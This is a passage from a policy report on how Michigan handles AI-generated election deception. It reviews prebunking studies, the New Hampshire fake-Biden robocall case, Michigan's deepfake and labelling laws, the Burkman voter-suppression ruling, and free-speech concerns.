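| Had confidence in the 2022 election (Brazil) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Had confidence in the 2022 election (Brazil, the third warmest toward Bolsonaro) | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

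These gains are useful, especially among the people most inclined to believe in fraud. But when the researchers questioned the Americans again in December and January, most effects of the credible sources were no longer detectable, though prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud.

The third experiment bears most directly on Benson's plan to tell voters that AI deception was coming. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues gave some Americans the prebunking articles with the opening warning and others the same articles without it. The articles without the warning improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while those with the warning improved none. The differences between the two versions were rarely large enough to rule out chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that warnings backfire. Both versions also reduced belief in specific false statements about elections.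 Among Republicans, that belief fell from 41.3% to 24.4% with the warning and to 19.7% without it.

This suggests that explaining how Michigan checks ballots helps voters more than warning them about people who lie. The state's *Inform yourself* page does both. It describes paper ballots and audits in detail, but only after a warning that people who doubt the elections "want to convince you not to vote". Carey and colleagues did not test warnings about AI, which might work differently. Their credible sources also differed from Benson's trusted messengers. A pastor may be persuasive because the congregation knows him, but he isn't speaking against his party.

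Early warnings can also be quick to produce. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, had a language model write prebunking articles on five election rumors and tested them on 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Everyone then read an article promoting one of the rumors. On a scale of 0 to 10, people who had read the prebunking article believed the rumor about half a point less than the others. Most of the difference came from those who had not read it, whose belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national count by about 0.2 points. That gain had faded a week later, but a smaller effect on belief in the rumor remained. Articles that no human had reviewed worked as well as reviewed ones, so an office with few staff could in principle answer a new rumor within hours.

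General trust is harder to change than belief in a single rumor, as the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024) concluded from a review of such studies. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, by Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), reports an exception. In the last four days before the 2024 election, the experiment assigned 871 conservative Republicans to either a course of roughly 24 lessons on election security, with quizzes and an AI tutor, or a similar course on the branches of government. The election security group ended up 9.6 points more confident in American elections on a 100-point scale, and was still 3.6 points more confident two weeks later. The researchers paid participants $8.85 on average, partly for correct quiz answers, which a state is unlikely to do for millions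 of voters.

In all these experiments, researchers showed people the material, but most people may never see it outside the laboratory. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked online behavior for *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content* and found that most Trump supporters encountered little material of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Stagnaro and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers mailed California voters information about ballot tracking and other protections, with no measurable effect on turnout. Measuring turnout comes closer to Benson's main concern than asking about trust in a survey, but nobody in these studies had to decide whether to believe a text message saying a polling place had flooded.

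## Responding to AI deception with the law

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or computer-generated message. A voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November.

### The fake Biden call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, was behind the call. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, reconstructs what he did from emails, texts and an interview. On the Saturday before the primary, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

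Kramer put the word "malarkey" in the script because it is a Biden catchphrase that gets people's attention. He also had the calls display a phone number he had found in a public filing, which belonged to someone running a campaign to write in Biden's name. The company he hired had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday.

On 8 February the FCC ruled that existing federal restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices. Such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, as a law firm's alert, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), pointed out. Benson, like many headlines, described the ruling as a ban when she spoke to the Senate. The FCC penalized Kramer for faking the caller ID rather than under this ruling. It fined him $6 million in September 2024, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million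 for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024). Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

The criminal case failed. In May 2024, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor charges of impersonating a candidate. Neither state law behind the charges depends on the use of AI. Prosecutors took 22 of the charges to trial, and the jury acquitted Kramer of all of them in June 2025, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer admitted arranging the call but testified that he wanted to warn people about AI. The defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. It also argued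 that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not on the ballot. Most of this defense applies only to New Hampshire's unusual primary, so the verdict is a poor guide to what a Michigan jury would do.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters had also sued. In November 2025 a federal judge awarded the voters $7,500 each and barred Kramer from making similar calls nationwide. The League said the judgment found violations of the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall law and two state laws. The League called the judgment a critical precedent, but Kramer never appeared in court, so nobody argued his side. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*.

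### How Nessel and Benson responded

Attorney General Dana Nessel acted first in Michigan. On 6 February 2024, she and 50 other attorneys general warned Life Corporation, whose equipment had placed the calls, to stop any unlawful calling. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel and Bipartisan National Task Force Issues Warning* (2024) said the company might otherwise be breaking federal robocall and caller ID laws and state consumer protection laws.

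Nessel also published a guide for voters. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Launches Website to Combat Election Misinformation from AI* (2024) announced it on 15 October, three weeks before the general election. Absentee voting had begun almost three weeks earlier, so the guide came too late for some voters. A later version, the Michigan Attorney General's *Protecting Michigan Voters from AI-Generated Election Misinformation*, explains what a deepfake is and refers readers to the state site where they can look up their polling place.

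Benson had no power to pursue the companies, and used the call to argue for new federal law. In her March testimony, she asked the Senate to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would have prohibited materially deceptive AI-made audio, images and video about federal candidates in political advertising. It would also have let the candidates have the material taken down and sue for damages. Benson also suggested longer sentences for people who use AI to commit existing federal crimes against voting rights. This idea drew less attention, but it was closer to her main worry about hyperlocal disinformation, because a false report of a flood at a polling place does not mention any candidate.

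Congress had not set a national standard for election deepfakes by August 2026, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes*, while about 29 states had laws in effect.

### Michigan's two rules

Michigan's own rules took effect on 13 February 2024, two weeks before its presidential primary. One, in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, requires labels on paid political advertisements made wholly or substantially with AI that contain AI-generated images, audio or video about candidates, elections or ballot questions. An audio label must last at least three seconds, and a video needs both a spoken label and four seconds of readable text. The maximum fine is $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one, and every advertisement aired counts as a separate violation. Satire and parody are exempt. MultiState's *Michigan AI Policy Overview* (2024)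 notes that the new laws also require disclosure on AI-made recorded phone messages.

The other rule makes it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" within 90 days before an election. The term means AI-made images, audio or video that falsely show a person's speech or conduct and would fool a reasonable viewer or listener. The law also requires proof of what the distributor knew and intended. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A second offense within five years of a conviction is a felony that carries up to five years in prison.

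A distributor can avoid the ban by including a disclaimer that the media has been manipulated and that the speech or conduct it depicts did not occur. The disclaimer must stay visible throughout a video and be read aloud at the beginning and end of an audio message.

### A copy of the robocall in Michigan

Suppose someone had sent Michigan voters the same call on 25 February 2024, two days before the state's primary, changing only the name of the state.

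| What the ban requires | The copied robocall |
|---|---|
| AI-made audio, image or video | Yes |
| False depiction of a person's speech or conduct | Yes, Biden never said it |
| A reasonable listener would believe it | Probably, given the voice and the catchphrase |
| The distributor knows it is false | Yes, the distributor ordered the recording |
| Distribution within 90 days before an election | Yes, and primaries count |
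| Intent to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, with harm reasonably likely | Doubtful |
| Intent to change voting behavior through the deception, with that result reasonably likely | Probably, since the script tells people not to vote on Tuesday |
| No adequate disclaimer | Yes, the call had none |

Harm to a candidate would be the hardest element to prove. Biden was on the ballot in Michigan, so a prosecutor could argue that keeping likely supporters at home would reduce his vote. But the script includes an appeal to elect Democrats in November, and the sender could claim, as Kramer did, that the purpose was to warn the public. Harm must also be reasonably likely, and the statute does not specify how much harm is enough. Benson told the Senate that nearly two million people voted in Michigan's primary, so 9,581 calls would be about one for every 200 voters. A conviction for this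 kind of call, the kind the public most associated with AI deception that year, seems possible but far from certain.

### What the ban leaves out

The ban does not cover Benson's leading example, a text message about long lines or a flooded polling place, because the message is not an image, audio or video and does not depict anyone. Adding a picture of the flood would not change this, because the picture would still need to show a person saying or doing something false. A cloned voice of a township clerk announcing that a polling place had moved would be illegal under the ban only if the sender meant to harm a candidate, so the ban would not apply to someone who just wanted to spread confusion.

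In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar in October 2023, Benson described bills that would require a disclaimer on any communication involving AI, "whether it's deceptively used or not", and would punish people who used AI to deceive voters about how or when to vote. The enacted labelling rule is much narrower than the one she had asked for, and the criminal ban does not meet her request on deception about how or when to vote.

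The bills had been closer to her first request. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023) describes the version that a House committee approved that October, after Benson's department had testified in support. That version required a disclaimer on any AI-made communication, paid or unpaid, that mentioned an election, candidate or ballot question. It also allowed jail for leaving the disclaimer off an advertisement, a penalty that the final law replaced with civil fines. Nobody testified against the bills, but some people raised concerns about the penalties and about making sure the bills caught only bad actors, which may explain the changes. Even this version did not make it an offense to lie about voting procedures, so Benson seems to have described the bills as broader than they were.

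The ban is also slow to enforce. The attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a group representing deceived voters can ask a court to order the distributor to stop. But the statute rules out preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders a judge can issue during a case. Plaintiffs must seek a permanent injunction and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the distributor knew the media was false. If a robocall went out two days before an election, voting would end long before a court could decide. This makes it easier for Michigan to punish someone for distributing a deepfake than to stop it from spreading, though there is a reason for caution, since a judge acting in a hurry might suppress a genuine recording.

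### An older law on lies about voting

Another Michigan law could apply to some false claims about voting, whether people or AI made them. It prohibits using bribery, menace or "other corrupt means or device" to influence or deter a voter. Nessel had used it against Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl over the 2020 robocalls that Benson later described to Detroit's city council. The calls, which went to nearly 12,000 Detroit residents, claimed that police and credit card companies would use records of mail voters to find people with old warrants or debts, and that health officials might use the records for mandatory vaccination.

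The Michigan Supreme Court settled what the law covers in *People v Burkman* (2024). The defendants had written to each other about wanting to "hi-jack" the election, and Khyla Craine, an official from Benson's department, had testified that the content of their call was generally false. The majority held that the call fell under "other corrupt means," but it narrowed the law because that phrase was broad enough to threaten ordinary campaign speech. When the offense consists only of speech that the constitution would otherwise protect, prosecutors must now show that the speech was intentionally false, related to voting requirements or procedures, and meant to deter or influence a vote. Two justices would have thrown out the charges because the callers had not threatened or promised to do anything themselves.

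The decision came on 13 June 2024, in time for the general election. Under the new test, a deliberate lie that a polling place has moved would probably be a crime, with or without AI. A lie about long lines or gunfire is harder to classify because it concerns conditions at the polling place. The Michigan Attorney General's *Court of Appeals Upholds Attorney General's Criminal Charges* (2024) reported that the lower court held in December that voting by mail is a procedure, and that false claims about what will happen to people who vote by mail are related to that procedure. The same reasoning might extend to false claims about what will happen to people who vote in person, but the court did not have to decide that.

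The older law also has heavier penalties than the deepfake ban, with up to five years in prison for a first offense. But Burkman and Wohl pleaded no contest and received one year of probation in December 2025, more than five years after the calls. The Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025) noted that Nessel's department had no part in the plea agreement, which was between the defendants and the court.

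### How Michigan has used the new rules

Accounts from 2026 seem to disagree about how often the AI laws have been used, but they almost certainly describe two different cases, since voters take complaints about labels to the Bureau of Elections while a candidate can go to court over a deepfake. State officials told Bridge Michigan they had received one campaign finance complaint about undisclosed AI since 2024. *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the law had been used once, in a state Senate candidate's lawsuit.

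The complaint appears to be one from June 2026 about a television ad attacking Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress. The ad seemed to show Donald Trump with a folder bearing Brink's picture. A Brink supporter said this was unlabelled AI, but the group behind the ad denied it. Michigan Advance ran the ad through two detection tools, and neither found clear signs of AI (*Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use*, 2026). A $250 fine would be trivial for the group, which had spent $365,000 on cable advertising.

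It was also unclear whether the labelling rule applied to federal races. Benson's department told Bridge Michigan that the campaign finance act excludes candidates for federal office from its definition of "candidate". The legislators had meant to include federal campaigns, and the rule mentions candidates for "federal, state, or local office". It also covers advertisements about any election to federal office in Michigan, regardless of who counts as a candidate. The department said it was still reviewing whether the rule might apply to other groups' spending on federal races. On the department's narrower reading, even an unlabelled fake Biden advertisement could fall outside the rule, although the law was written ahead of a presidential election.

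The lawsuit almost certainly concerned Jason Tunney, a Republican who ran in a special state Senate primary in February 2026. Unlabelled AI videos falsely showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ messages. This looks like a much easier case under the ban than the robocall, because the videos depicted the candidate they were apparently meant to hurt. Tunney told Michigan News Source that state police were investigating, but the attorney general's office said it had no investigation at the time. Tunney also sued a right-wing media personality, according to MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*. The ban provides for court orders and legal fees but not damages, so he is presumably seeking the money under another law.

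Both cases came well after 2024, so apparently nobody invoked either rule during the election Benson had prepared for. That is only weak evidence that deepfakes were rare in Michigan, since people who saw one may not have recognized it or known where to complain. The rules also did not cover other kinds of AI error, such as Grok's false answer about ballot deadlines, which named Michigan but was neither a paid advertisement nor a fake depiction of anyone.

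A count of incidents would not show how many votes they changed. Biden won New Hampshire's primary as a write-in candidate despite Kramer's call, but his win does not show how many people stayed home because of it. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Jackson that political advertisements usually do not change voters' minds about candidates. That is somewhat reassuring about attack ads, but less so about messages that try to keep people from voting.

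### Free speech and unnoticed labels

The Constitution strongly protects political speech, which limits any such law. Candidates in Montana have sued over their state's AI election law, which carries up to two years in prison, after legislators complained about altered images on campaign mailers. Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* quotes their claim that the law "patently violates the First Amendment". Michigan's ban has some protection against a similar challenge because it requires knowing falsehood and intent to deceive, and it allows speech that carries a disclaimer. Obvious parody should also be safe, since a reasonable viewer would not believe it.

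Lies about voting procedures may be easier to prohibit than deceptive media about candidates. The ACLU of Michigan (2023), a civil liberties group, argued in the Burkman case that a narrow ban on intentional lies about the time, place, manner or consequences of voting would be constitutional if it applied only to speakers who meant to disenfranchise voters. Such a ban would cover more of Benson's examples than the deepfake ban does.

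Brennen doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference, partly because research has found that voters typically do not notice disclaimers in advertisements. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored Michigan's law, credits it with preventing something worse. He argued that campaigns in 2026 mostly produced absurd satire when they could as easily have made realistic videos of opponents saying damaging things. There is some evidence that campaigns paid attention to the law, since one advertisement for Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate for governor, ended with an AI version of Nessel explaining that Michigan law required the disclaimer. But this shows only that one willing campaign labeled its work, and the makers of the Tunney videos did not label theirs.

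Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped write the law, called it "really strong" compared with other states' laws. She worries about places with no law to stop a deepfake from swinging an election, and about politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as AI. Labels do little to solve the second problem, because an unlabeled recording could be real or an illegal fake.

Brennen would rather lawmakers target deception regardless of whether it involves AI, Photoshop or an actor. Michigan's older election law already does this for lies about voting procedures.
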